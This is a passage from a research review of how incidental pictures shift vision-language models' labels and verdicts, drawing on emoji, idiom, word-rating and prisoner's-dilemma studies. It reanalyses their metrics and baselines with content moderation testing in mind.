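The facilitation scores for the entity questions mostly fit the accuracy figures. For sentiment, several contradict them. This table gives the change in accuracy relative to the noise image, next to the facilitation score for the same comparison:

| Sentiment task | Guiding: accuracy | Guiding: facilitation | Misleading: accuracy | Misleading: facilitation |
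|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | +0.049 | +0.202 | −0.073 | +0.127 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | +0.020 | −0.196 | −0.089 | −0.571 |
| Llama-3.2 | +0.114 | −0.831 | −0.040 | −1.299 |
| Phi-3.5 | +0.086 | +0.199 | −0.748 | −2.685 |

Llama-3.2 was right 95.0% of the time with the guiding emoji and 83.6% with noise, but its facilitation score was −0.831, which means the guiding emoji cut the correct word's probability by more than half. Qwen2.5-VL was less accurate with the misleading emoji than with noise, but the emoji's facilitation score was positive. Across both tasks and all three kinds of picture, accuracy and facilitation moved in opposite directions in 5 of 24 comparisons.

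Yoshida and colleagues suggest that extra pictures may confuse a model when a task is easy to solve from text. That could explain a drop in accuracy, but Llama-3.2's accuracy went up. A better explanation is that the two scores measure different things. Accuracy depends on which candidate has the higher probability, while facilitation tracks the probability of only one candidate.

The two candidates also have to share the total probability with every other word the model could produce next. The average log-probability of the correct sentiment word for Llama-3.2 was −12.08 with the guiding emoji and −11.38 with noise, or roughly 6 and 11 in a million. Almost all of the probability was on other words. The model may have been likely to begin with "The" or a capitalised "Positive", but the study does not report the alternatives. (Those averages imply a facilitation score of −0.70 instead of −0.831.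 The study does not explain the discrepancy, but the sign is the same.)

Researchers already knew about this problem from multiple-choice tests of language models. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that different wordings of one idea, such as "computer" and "PC", take probability from each other. A low score for one wording may therefore be weak evidence of whether the model favours that answer.

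A moderation example shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose a post breaks a rule, so the correct answer is "violates". The model gives these probabilities with a noise image and with a photograph:

| | Noise image | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| "violates" | 0.020 | 0.010 |
| "allowed" | 0.025 | 0.002 |
| All other words | 0.955 | 0.988 |
| Margin | −0.22 | +1.61 |

With the photograph, the probability of "violates" fell from 0.020 to 0.010, but the probability of "allowed" fell much further. If the system compares only the two answers, its score for a violation therefore rises from 0.44 to 0.83 and the verdict changes from wrong to right. The facilitation score for "violates", $\log(0.010/0.020) = -0.69$, would on its own suggest that the photograph pushed the model away from the correct answer.

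The discrepancy is easy to see if we split the probability of "violates" into two factors. Let $S$ be the combined probability of the two answers, and let $q$ be the share of $S$ that belongs to "violates". Then

$$F = \Delta \log S + \Delta \log q$$

where $\Delta$ means the change from the noise image to the photograph. In the example, $\log S$ falls by 1.32 and $\log q$ rises by 0.63, which gives −0.69. The margin is $\log(q/(1-q))$, so it depends only on the share. Llama-3.2's results probably have the same cause, with the guiding emoji making both sentiment words less likely but improving the balance between them. The published averages cannot prove this, because accuracy can rise while a few answers become much worse.

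### Which measure suits moderation

For a moderation system that chooses between two answers, the change in margin is the better measure. A tester who already has facilitation scores can get it by calculating one for each answer and subtracting:

$$\Delta m = F_{\text{violates}} - F_{\text{allowed}}$$

In the example, this is −0.69 − (−2.53), or about 1.83 after rounding. Anything that raises or lowers both answers by the same factor cancels out.

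Research on the internal workings of language models supports this choice. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) notes that the difference between a model's raw scores for two answers equals the log-odds between them, which is the margin. The study prefers a measure based on this difference to a count of changed answers because it also detects shifts too small to change the answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared probability with the score difference in experiments that copy internal values from one run of a model into another. The two measures gave different results for which parts of the input mattered most for recalling a fact, so the choice of metric can change the conclusion drawn from the same data.

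Raw probability is still useful because, as *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out, it shows how an answer ranks against the rest of the vocabulary, and so whether the model would produce it. This matters when a moderation system lets the model write freely. If a photograph lowers the combined probability of "violates" and "allowed" from 0.95 to 0.10, the model may refuse or write something else, even if the margin stays the same.

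A tester should therefore report the combined probability alongside the margin. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple check on whether the other words could change the result. If one answer has a probability of 0.55 and the other has 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could all belong to synonyms of the second answer and the first would still be more likely. Llama-3.2's sentiment answers are far from passing this check, so even the margin between its two candidates may poorly predict what it would have written.

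Listing the permitted answers in the prompt and adding a worked example usually raises their combined probability. With two examples, competing wordings could have affected at most 5% of the answers from the instruction-trained models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested. But listing the answers made some older models substantially less accurate. When testing a deployed system, it is safer to keep the operator's prompt and measure the combined probability than to rewrite the prompt to raise it.

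### Noise as a baseline

The results also depend on the comparison picture. Yoshida and colleagues used noise to remove the presence effect, so that the score would reflect only what a picture shows. This works if noise affects the model as a bland picture would, but Llama-3.2's sentiment accuracy fell from 92.1% with text alone to 83.6% with noise. Accuracy with the guiding emoji was 11.4 points higher than with noise but only 2.9 points higher than with text alone, so most of the emoji's advantage over noise comes from the harm done by the noise. With the neutral emoji, accuracy was 5.4 points higher than with noise but 3.1 points lower than with text alone.

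Scrambling a picture may not give a neutral comparison either. When Wang, Wang and Ding shuffled the visual tokens of the correct picture for a question, accuracy changed by a median of only 0.8 points, so the models could evidently still use most of the content.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, generally recommend comparing two meaningful inputs that differ in one respect. For example, to find where a model handles landmarks, they would compare "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". They warn that results from adding noise can depend heavily on the amount added. Their advice concerns the internal values of language models, but the reasoning extends to pictures. A test of whether a rifle on a wall makes a system stricter would be more informative if it compared the rifle with an umbrella photographed on the same wall rather than with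 random pixels.

### Pictures that give away the answer

The guiding emoji displayed the correct label, so the large effect on Phi-3.5 does not show that irrelevant pictures can overwhelm a model's reading of text. Before the main experiment, the researchers confirmed that every model could identify the sentiment of each emoji. A model that ignored the sentence and named the emoji's sentiment would score 100% with guiding emojis and 0% with misleading ones. Phi-3.5 scored 99.8% and 16.4%, so it must have given opposite answers depending on the emoji for at least 83.4% of the sentences.

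This shows that Phi-3.5 followed an answer cue. That is a weakness, because the question was about the sentence and the emoji should not have changed the label. But a picture of a lake or a hunting rifle doesn't display the word "violates", so we can't use this result to estimate how much such a picture would change a moderation verdict. Treating the emoji as relevant may also have been reasonable, since people use emojis to show tone. In a real post, a laughing face might turn an apparent insult into a joke, which would make it a probative image.

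The guiding pictures for the entity questions were often also evidence for the answers. For example, a photograph of Roman Turek in a goaltender's pads shows the answer to the question about his position, and a model that uses it is doing what its developers trained it to do.

Yoshida and colleagues interpret the effects as a sign that VLMs may share some mechanisms with human cognition, but their experiments resemble the classic ones less than the shared terms suggest. In Meyer and Schvaneveldt's study, the correct response was "yes" for both BREAD with BUTTER and BREAD with DOCTOR, so the association did not tell students which key to press. An emoji that displays one of the two permitted answers does point the model to a particular response. The researchers also describe any negative facilitation score as negative priming, but Tipper used the term for slower responses to something a person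 had just ignored, whereas a misleading emoji reduces accuracy because the model fails to ignore it.

*Prompts Without Evidence* (2026), a study of medical VLMs, defines priming even more broadly, as the way textual and visual cues shape a model's output. Under that definition, almost any use of an image counts as priming, including reading the answer off it. A moderation test needs a narrower definition that excludes pictures containing evidence or an answer.

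Grouping pictures as guiding or misleading can also hide whether a particular picture makes a moderation system stricter. A guiding picture would push a harmful post towards "violates" and a harmless one towards "allowed", so a strong average effect could combine shifts in opposite directions. The emoji results have this limitation, and because they use only one emoji per sentiment, they could also depend on details of those drawings. A moderation study should use several pictures of each kind and report the change in margin for each kind, separately for harmful and harmless posts.

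The unrelated pictures in the entity questions come closest to incidental images. In all four models, they lowered accuracy by 3.1 to 5.5 percentage points compared with text alone, while noise changed it by no more than 2.0 points. Wang, Wang and Ding found a similar loss with mismatched pictures. Some of the unrelated pictures might still have suggested a wrong answer, for instance if a question about one athlete came with a photograph of another. The neutral emoji raised accuracy on sentiment in two models and lowered it in the other two.

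## Whether an image's presence or its content changes labels

The emoji in the sentiment task displayed an answer. A better test of incidental images would keep the text fixed, attach pictures that suggest different answers without displaying one, and use a rule that makes the pictures irrelevant. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, 2026) built such a test from idioms.

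### Idioms with and without pictures

Omar and colleagues built the Misleading-Image Stress Test (MIST) from 200 English phrases that can be figurative or literal. For example, "kicked the bucket" means "died" in a sentence about a grandfather's illness but is literal in a sentence about spilled water. They took one sentence for each phrase, 100 figurative and 100 literal. Each sentence appears in three versions: alone, with an aligned picture that shows the meaning used in the sentence, and with a misleading picture that shows the other meaning. The pictures came from an existing dataset of model-generated images in about fifty art styles.

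The task is to give the phrase one of four labels:

- **Fully Figurative:** the literal words play no part, as in "kicked the bucket" for "died".
- **Weak Figurative:** the meaning is figurative but still has a link to the words, as in "racing against the clock", since clocks measure time.
- **Figurative and Literal:** both readings are active, as when a man in a crowded bar steadies himself with his "back against the wall".
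- **Fully Literal:** only the literal reading is active, as when a chef puts cucumbers in a "pickle jar".

Annotators first decide whether the phrase has its literal meaning in the sentence. If it does, they decide whether it also has a figurative meaning there. If it does not, they set the sentence aside and ask whether the idiom in general has any link to its literal words. The guidelines require them to label from the sentence alone and to treat a distracting picture as if it were hidden. Both pictures are therefore incidental, and both are suggestive.

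Thirteen VLMs, ranging from small open models to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, labelled every sentence in all three versions. The researchers used four prompts, with and without worked examples and with and without written reasoning. They had the models pick the most probable answer every time, so random word choice should explain few of the changes. In the main experiment, each prompt with a picture also included a paragraph instructing the model to ignore the picture.

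### How many labels changed

Compared with the sentence alone, an aligned picture changed 20.5% of labels and a misleading one changed 19.4%. As a baseline, the researchers kept the picture and deleted the paragraph about disregarding it, which changed 11.6%. All thirteen models changed more labels in the picture comparisons than in the baseline. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Aligned picture added | Misleading picture added | Paragraph deleted | Differing labels that moved toward the picture |
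|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10.0% | 9.1% | 7.7% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 10.9% | 11.8% | 7.9% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.9% | 19.2% | 10.6% | 30% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 20.0% | 18.5% | 7.9% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1% | 29.1% | 15.2% | 50% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.2% | 39.6% | 29.3% | 52% |
| All thirteen | 20.5% | 19.4% | 11.6% | 37% |

The last column covers only the labels that differed between the aligned and the misleading picture. It gives the share of those labels that moved toward the reading shown in the misleading picture. We would expect 50% if the reading shown made no difference.

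Omar and colleagues also tested whether each model could replace a human annotator, by checking whether it agreed with a panel at least as well as one of the panel's own members did. Seven models passed in at least one configuration. An aligned picture still changed some labels from each of these seven, 15.9% on average, compared with 25.8% for the six that never passed.

In the comparison with the text alone, adding a picture also added the paragraph about disregarding it, so the figures of about 20% combine the effects of both changes. We can still calculate a minimum for the picture. If adding the picture without the paragraph changes a share $p$ of labels, and then adding the paragraph changes 11.6%, the two steps together can change at most $p + 11.6\%$. They changed about 20%, so $p$ must be at least 8%. For GPT-5.2 the minimum is only about 2%. The true shares are probably higher,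 because the researchers report the same pattern with prompts that never mentioned the picture.

The baseline also comes from a single prompt edit rather than a repeat of the same input, which would have measured the models' ordinary instability directly. Deleting an instruction could reasonably change some answers, so 11.6% probably overstates that instability.

### Whether the two pictures had the same effect

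Omar and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the presence of a picture, regardless of which picture it is. *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models* (2026) mentions a similar pattern, with some models changing how often they cooperated after any image. But the MIST figures don't support such a clear distinction between presence and content, because two pictures can change the same number of labels without changing the same ones.

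The aligned and misleading pictures led to different labels in 17.1% of cases (1,776 out of 10,400). If only the presence of a picture mattered, this figure would be close to the models' ordinary instability, but it exceeds even the 11.6% from the prompt edit. The added paragraph cannot explain these differences because the prompt was identical in both conditions.

The three rates also limit how large a pure presence effect could be. Let $s$ be the share of labels that changed to the same new label with both pictures, and $d$ the share that changed with both pictures but to different labels. Adding the two change rates counts both groups twice. The 17.1% counts $d$ once and leaves out $s$, so

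$$20.5 + 19.4 - 17.1 = 2s + d$$

The left side is 22.8, so $s$, the share of labels that changed in the same way with both pictures, is at most 11.4%. The added paragraph may have caused some of those changes.

It is more accurate to say that the choice of picture affected the labels but did not shift them toward the reading it depicted. Here, this counts as a content effect without the expected direction. The picture's art style, objects or layout could all have affected the answer.

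Contrary to the researchers' expectation, 63% of the differing labels moved away from the reading in the misleading picture. The researchers suggest that models may actively suppress the picture. In one analysis, GPT-5.2 changed 14 labels when it received an aligned picture, and only 2 moved toward the depicted reading. But a label that is already Fully Figurative can only move away from the figurative end, so a model that changed labels at random would also move fewer than half of them toward the depicted reading.

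The comparison between the two pictures avoids that problem, because an irrelevant difference between them should move labels equally in both directions. But the 1,776 differences come from only 200 sentences, repeated across 13 models and 4 prompts, so they are not independent. The average shifts were also small. The researchers calculated one for each model and type of sentence, using the prompt most favourable to the picture's influence, and 23 of the 26 had a 95% interval that included zero.

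### How labels can change while accuracy does not

The models' labels matched the human annotators' majority label 54.4% of the time without a picture, 53.7% with an aligned picture and 54.7% with a misleading one. Measuring accuracy alone would have shown almost no effect from the pictures.

Accuracy depends on the balance between gains and losses. Let $g$ be the share of labels that go from wrong to right, $l$ the share that go from right to wrong, and $w$ the share that go from one wrong label to another. Then

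$$\text{change rate} = g + l + w, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = g - l$$

A hypothetical breakdown shows how the published totals for aligned pictures could arise. Out of 1,000 labels, 544 are right without a picture, and 205 change when the picture is added. If 80 of those go from right to wrong, 73 from wrong to right and 52 from one wrong label to another, 537 are right with the picture. Accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points, although about one label in five changes.

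If the changes had been random, with every label equally likely to change and the new label picked at random from the other three, accuracy would have fallen by about 8 points. The changes were probably concentrated instead on sentences where two labels were almost equally plausible, so switching between them was about as likely to help as to hurt. The results fit this explanation: among the seven stronger models, 71% of the changes between the two pictures stayed on the same side of the figurative-literal divide, for example from Weak to Fully Figurative. A system that only had to choose between "figurative" and "literal" would have changed far fewer answers.

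Moderation systems often have only two labels, which makes $w$ zero. Accuracy then stays the same only if gains equal losses, and gains cannot exceed the number of verdicts that were initially wrong. A system that is wrong on 5% of posts could therefore change at most 10% of its verdicts without changing its accuracy. One that is wrong on 30%, perhaps because the test contains only borderline posts, could change up to 60%.

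This may be why Cai and colleagues found that unrelated images clearly reduced accuracy, while Omar and colleagues did not. Qwen2.5-VL-7B initially answered 85.9% of the science questions correctly, so a changed answer was much more likely to go from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

### What the idiom experiment leaves open

Both pictures in MIST relate to the phrase, so the experiment does not test whether a picture unrelated to the sentence would change as many labels. All the sentences are in English and come from one collection of idioms.

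The researchers also turned off the models' built-in reasoning modes, though two of the four prompts asked for written reasoning. Systems that reason at length before answering might behave differently. Cai and colleagues offer a little evidence on this. On the science questions, the most damaging unrelated image lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, but lowered the accuracy of R1-OneVision-7B, a reasoning model built from it, by only 3.6. However, the reasoning model was less accurate to begin with, and asking the original model to reason step by step did not reduce its drop in accuracy.

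It is also unclear whether people would be better at ignoring the pictures. Six fluent English speakers labelled the sentences in two groups of three, with 100 sentences per group. One group knew the purpose of the study and had experience with the task, while the other had only the guidelines. No annotator saw the same phrase with two different pictures. This kept the annotators from guessing the purpose, but it meant the researchers could not calculate a human change rate.

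They instead compared how well the annotators agreed with each other. The informed group's agreement score was 0.65 out of 1 with both aligned and misleading pictures. The other group scored 0.62 with aligned pictures and 0.52 with misleading ones. This drop might be noise, because with 50 sentences per condition the study could detect only differences of about 0.20 or more. Agreement is also an indirect measure. If a misleading picture pushed all three annotators to the same wrong label, they would still agree perfectly.

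### Rating words beside photographs

The word-rating study by Jiang and colleagues includes photographs with no intended connection to the text, and its comparison with human ratings gave clearer results. They asked five VLMs to rate 2,082 English words for concreteness, from 1 (very abstract) to 5 (very concrete), and 2,108 words for imagery, meaning how easily a word brings a mental picture to mind, from 1 to 7. Large groups of people had rated the same words in earlier research. The question was always about the word in general, so the correct rating did not depend on the attached picture.

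The researchers presented each word under six conditions: no picture, a white square, random noise, a photograph found by searching for the word in the research database ImageNet, one found the same way in Wikimedia Commons, and an ImageNet photograph found for a different word. They created the mismatches by shuffling the ImageNet photographs among the words, so the matched and mismatched ImageNet conditions used the same pictures. They averaged each model's ratings over five wordings of the question.

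They measured the typical size of a model's error as the root mean square error:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2}$$

where $\hat{y}_i$ is the model's rating of word $i$, $y_i$ is the average human rating and $N$ is the number of words. The errors for concreteness, in points on the five-point scale, were:

| Words and model | No picture | White | Noise | Mismatched | ImageNet match | Wikimedia match |
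|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: Gemma 3 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Abstract: InternVL3 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Abstract: LLaVA 1.5 | 1.91 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| Abstract: Pixtral | 1.56 | 0.70 | 1.36 | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| Abstract: Qwen2.5-VL | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Concrete: Gemma 3 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 1.51 | 1.97 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
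| Concrete: InternVL3 | 1.07 | 1.27 | 2.26 | 1.97 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Concrete: LLaVA 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Concrete: Pixtral | 0.58 | 1.08 | 0.83 | 1.81 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Concrete: Qwen2.5-VL | 1.14 | 1.28 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

For Gemma 3, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, matched photographs increased the error on abstract words and reduced it on concrete ones because they raised the ratings of both. Without a picture, these three models rated abstract words about half a point too high and concrete words between half a point and a point too low. The ImageNet photographs raised their ratings by 0.18 to 0.35 points for abstract words and 0.27 to 0.40 points for concrete ones.

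Of the other two models, LLaVA 1.5 gave nearly the same concreteness ratings in every condition. Pixtral's ratings of abstract words were 0.77 points higher with ImageNet photographs than with a white square, but 0.36 points lower than with no picture. A tester who compared the photographs only with the no-picture condition would therefore have concluded that their content lowered Pixtral's ratings of these words, when it raised them.

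### A push and a scramble

Rank correlation measures how closely a model's ordering of the words matches people's, regardless of the overall level of its ratings. A score of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means there is no relationship. Without a picture, four of the models scored between 0.60 and 0.80 for concreteness, while LLaVA 1.5 scored 0.04, so it could hardly do the task. The four models' scores stayed in a similar range with matched ImageNet photographs (0.63 to 0.78) but fell to between −0.01 and 0.21 with mismatched ones.

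Matched photographs therefore shifted the ratings but mostly preserved the order of the words, as a shift in every margin would. Mismatched photographs almost erased that order. A moderation model whose scores shifted would become stricter or more lenient, and its operator could partly compensate by moving the threshold. No threshold would fix a loss of order, because the scores would no longer separate posts that break the rule from posts that don't.

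Mismatched photographs did not shift ratings in a consistent direction overall, but they tended to lower them for concrete words. Compared with a white square, they lowered Gemma 3's, InternVL3's and Pixtral's ratings of these words by 0.6 to 0.7 points and left the other two models' ratings almost unchanged. The models might have treated the mismatch as a sign that the word was hard to picture. The loss of order could also explain the drop, because concrete words lose their high ratings if ratings no longer depend on the word.

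Noise images also lowered rank correlation, from 0.78 to −0.11 for InternVL3 and from 0.80 to 0.43 for Gemma 3. This is another reason not to use noise as the only comparison image.

Mismatched photographs hurt performance in the rating task far more than anything in MIST, where accuracy barely changed. The rating task's text was only a short question about one word, so the picture had less text to compete with. The standard prompts also did not mention the picture, so the question could reasonably be taken to be about either the word or the photograph. A moderation prompt with a whole post and a written rule is less ambiguous, so its results may be closer to those of MIST.

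### People rating the same words

An attached photograph might also lead people to think that it matters. To check this, Jiang and colleagues recruited 50 participants to rate 500 of the words for imagery, chosen evenly from the hardest to the easiest to picture. Each participant rated 100 different words, half with a white square and half with an ImageNet photograph, so every word received five ratings in each condition. These are the errors and average changes on the seven-point scale, compared with the published human ratings:

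| | Error, white | Error, photograph | Error on hard-to-picture words, white | Error on hard-to-picture words, photograph | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.43 | +0.39 |
| Gemma 3 | 1.41 | 2.03 | 1.58 | 2.65 | +1.15 |
| InternVL3 | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.33 | 1.89 | +0.70 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 1.93 | 2.26 | 2.61 | 3.05 | +0.51 |
| Pixtral | 1.36 | 2.02 | 1.19 | 2.63 | +1.77 |
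| Qwen2.5-VL | 1.42 | 1.76 | 1.62 | 2.32 | +1.02 |

The photographs influenced people in the same direction as the models, but less. People's overall error rose by 0.04 points, which was not significant, while the models' errors rose by 0.23 to 0.66 points.

Three of the researchers also judged how well each photograph matched its word. They found 236 clear matches, 189 weak or ambiguous ones and 75 photographs that were unrelated or misleading. Compared with the white square, a clearly matching photograph raised people's ratings by 0.51 points and the models' by 0.52 to 1.91. An unrelated or misleading photograph raised people's ratings by only 0.05 points, but the models' by 0.30 to 1.65.

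People therefore seem to have discounted the photographs that didn't fit, while the models did so only partly. The evidence is limited, because it comes from 75 words and the three judges often disagreed about the matches (0.40 on the usual agreement scale). The shuffled photographs also cast some doubt on it, because they did not raise imagery ratings consistently. Each of the 75 photographs came from a search for its word, so some may have been loosely related to the word in ways that the models picked up and the judges did not count.

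### Evidence from inside the models

Jiang and colleagues also checked whether the photographs affected the models' internal vectors. They trained probes, simple statistical models that predict a word's human rating from these vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about the rating, but not that the VLM uses it. With Qwen2.5-VL, probes predicted ratings about as well with a white square or noise as with no picture, but worse with matched photographs. This was true even when the probes used only the vectors at the words' positions.

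A second analysis compared the final-layer vectors with and without an image. The vectors stayed similar when the image was a white square or noise but differed much more when it was a photograph.

These results show that real photographs change how the model represents the text, but they are weaker evidence that the model loses information about the word. The photographs add variation unrelated to concreteness, which makes concreteness harder to recover with a probe even if the original information is still there. Qwen2.5-VL's own answers didn't become less orderly either, with a rank correlation for concreteness of 0.60 without a picture and 0.63 with matched ImageNet photographs. The researchers left the mismatched photographs out of these analyses, so we can't compare the internal effects of matched and mismatched photographs.

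They also estimated how much each input token contributed to Qwen2.5-VL's answer for one word, "nature", which people had rated 2.92 for concreteness. With a white square, image tokens made up 0.2% of the total contribution and the model answered 3. With the ImageNet photograph, the share was 7.8% and the answer was 5. With the Wikimedia photograph, the share was 9.9% and the answer was again 5. The image's share was small even when the answer moved by two points, but this is only one word and the figures are approximate.

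### When an image pushes answers in one direction

*Prompts Without Evidence* summarises the emoji study by Yoshida and colleagues as finding that images systematically shift responses in the intended direction. The idiom results show that this does not hold in general. Differences between the models cannot fully explain the conflict, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B took part in all three studies:

| Picture | How it relates to the question | Result for Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
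|---|---|---|
| Emoji beside a sentence to classify as positive or negative | Displays one of the two answers | 93.0% correct with the right emoji, 80.8% with the wrong one |
| ImageNet photograph matched to a word | Makes the word seem easy to picture | Imagery ratings 1.02 points higher than with a white square |
| Photograph matched to a different word | No intended relation | Imagery ratings 0.44 points lower than with a white square, concreteness ratings 0.07 higher |
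| Picture of an idiom's literal or figurative reading | Depicts one reading of the phrase | Half of the differing labels moved toward the picture |

One possible explanation is that a picture shifts answers in a particular direction when it is relevant to the quality being judged and the model uses it as evidence. The first three rows fit this explanation well. An emoji has a sentiment, and a photograph that fits a word suggests that the word is easy to picture. A photograph chosen for a different word doesn't provide that evidence.

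The idioms seem to be a counterexample, since a picture of a man kicking a bucket is relevant to whether the phrase is meant literally. The instruction to disregard the picture may have stopped the models from using it as evidence. Omar and colleagues found similar change rates without the instruction, but they don't report the direction of those changes, which would show whether the instruction had this effect.

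The pictures may also have had little effect on the labels because the text usually made the main reading clear. About 87% of the human labels for figurative sentences were on the figurative side, and 86% of those for literal sentences were on the literal side. The remaining uncertainty about figurative sentences was mostly over whether the idiom had a weak link to its literal words, and a picture of either reading does little to resolve that.

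This explanation doesn't work as well for the literal sentences. It was often unclear whether these also had a figurative meaning, and a figurative picture might well suggest that they did. Yet only 35% of the differing labels on these sentences moved toward the misleading picture. The instruction warned that a literal-looking picture does not make a phrase Fully Literal, and the models may have overcorrected by avoiding that label when they received a literal picture.

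The hypothesis therefore needs the further condition that the text leaves the relevant question open. Even this condition describes only a tendency, because Phi-3.5 followed the wrong emoji on the great majority of the sentiment sentences, although it could classify most of them correctly from the text. A picture that displays an answer can evidently override clear text in some models.

It would also be circular to conclude that a model treated a picture as evidence just because its answers moved in the picture's direction, since no result could then count against the hypothesis. A fair test has to change how relevant the picture seems without changing the picture. The "possibly related" wording in the experiments with irrelevant text did something similar. It usually changed more answers, but mostly toward "no" whatever the sentence was about. This is better evidence that apparent relevance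 increases a model's sensitivity than that it determines the direction in which answers change.

For moderation, the hypothesis predicts that a photograph of a lake would change some borderline verdicts in both directions. A photograph of a rifle would raise the margin under a rule against threats, mainly for posts that could be read as either a threat or a harmless remark. Under a rule against demeaning people, the same photograph should have little consistent effect on the margin, because a rifle has no bearing on whether the text is an insult.

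## Images that suggest kindness, threat or credibility

Several recent studies tested how vision-language models respond to pictures that suggest kindness, aggression, approval or credibility. The models played a game, predicted whether a user would repost news, or answered moral questions. No model was asked to apply a platform's rules, so the relevance of each result depends on how closely the task resembles moderation.

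### A game with kind and aggressive pictures

In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Kenneth Ong (2026) had six VLMs play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player lost 1 dollar if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, that player lost nothing and the other lost 5. In any single round, a player loses less by defecting, whatever the other player does, but both players lose more if both defect than if both cooperate.

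The prompt described a repeated game, in which cooperating early can benefit a player because the opponent may cooperate in return. But every prompt also stated that there were no prior rounds, so the "200 rounds" in the results are 200 separate first moves to which no opponent responded.

Ong used image generators to make 30 pictures of people being kind and helpful and 30 of people being selfish and aggressive. Each model made 200 choices with each picture. These are the average numbers of defections per 200 choices:

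| Model | Kind pictures | Aggressive pictures | Difference in percentage points | Published effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6 | 3.2 | 1.3 | 1.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 3.2 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 183.4 | 193.5 | 5.0 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.6 | 76.8 | 8.6 | 1.97 |
| Pixtral-12B | 126.3 | 146.5 | 10.1 | 1.24 |
| LLaMA-3.2-11B | 158.8 | 158.9 | under 0.1 | 0.01 |

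Five of the six models defected significantly more often when shown the aggressive pictures, and LLaMA-3.2 showed no difference. The pictures had no bearing on the payoffs, so incidental image content changed the five models' choices, in the direction the pictures suggest.

### Large effect sizes and small changes

The effect sizes make the influence look stronger than it was. Cohen's d divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the values around them:

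$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{aggressive}} - \bar{x}_{\text{kind}}}{s}$$

Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.8 large. GPT-4o's published d is 1.31, even though it defected only about 3 times in 200 with the aggressive pictures, because the spread $s$ was also small, at about 2.8 defections.

The spread is small partly because each value is a total over 200 choices, and adding up many choices evens out their randomness. Suppose every picture in a group had the same effect, so that the totals varied only by chance. If $p$ is the average defection rate, $\Delta$ is the difference in rate between the two groups and $n$ is the number of choices per picture, then approximately

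$$d = \frac{n\Delta}{\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{n}\,\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Using 800 choices per picture instead of 200 would therefore double d without changing the models' behaviour. If we treat each of GPT-4o's choices as a separate value ($n = 1$), d is only about 0.13.

The published values are also about 1.4 times as large as the averages and standard deviations in the same table imply. For Qwen2.5-VL, the table implies 1.37, not the published 1.97. The ratio is close to $\sqrt{2}$ for all five models that showed a difference, so the cause may be an error in the formula. Ong puts the practical change at roughly 5–10% and says it may not matter much in some uses.

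A small change in behaviour can also understate how much a picture influenced the model. GPT-4o's odds of defecting were about five times as high with the aggressive pictures, compared with 1.5 times for Qwen2.5-VL. But GPT-4o almost always cooperated, so even a fivefold increase in the odds barely changed how often it defected. The same increase would raise a defection rate of 50% to 84%. The experiment can't show whether the pictures would have that effect, because it included no version of the game in which GPT-4o defected about half the time.

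### Differences between individual pictures

The standard deviations also show that pictures within the same group had different effects. With a defection rate of 79%, chance alone would give LLaMA-3.2's totals a standard deviation of about 5.7, but the figure for the kind pictures was 17.5. LLaMA-3.2 therefore seems to have responded to individual pictures, but not according to whether they showed kindness or aggression.

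Pixtral's totals varied even more, with a standard deviation of 24.8 among the kind pictures, which is larger than the average difference of 20.2 between the kind and aggressive groups. A test that used only one picture from each group could easily have shown no difference, or a difference in the opposite direction.

### The comparison with no picture

Ong also ran each model 200 times without a picture. Pixtral defected 74 times in these runs, compared with an average of 126 times with kind pictures and 147 with aggressive ones. For Pixtral, attaching a picture mattered more than whether the picture showed kindness or aggression.

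This difference would affect a system that always chooses the more probable answer. Pixtral was more likely to cooperate than defect without a picture, but more likely to defect with the average picture of either kind. Qwen2.5-VL was more likely to cooperate in all three conditions, so its choice would usually have stayed the same.

In the text-only run, Qwen2.5-VL defected 80 times, close to its average of 77 with aggressive pictures and well above its average of 60 with kind ones. The kind pictures seem to have made it more cooperative, while the aggressive ones made little difference. LLaMA-3.2 defected 172 times without a picture and about 159 times with either type, so pictures may have made it slightly more cooperative.

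Without a picture, Claude 3.5 Haiku never defected and Gemini 2.0 Flash always did, so adding one could only make Haiku defect more and Gemini defect less. Ong notes that some models changed their behaviour with any image and suggests distraction as a possible reason, but does not settle the question.

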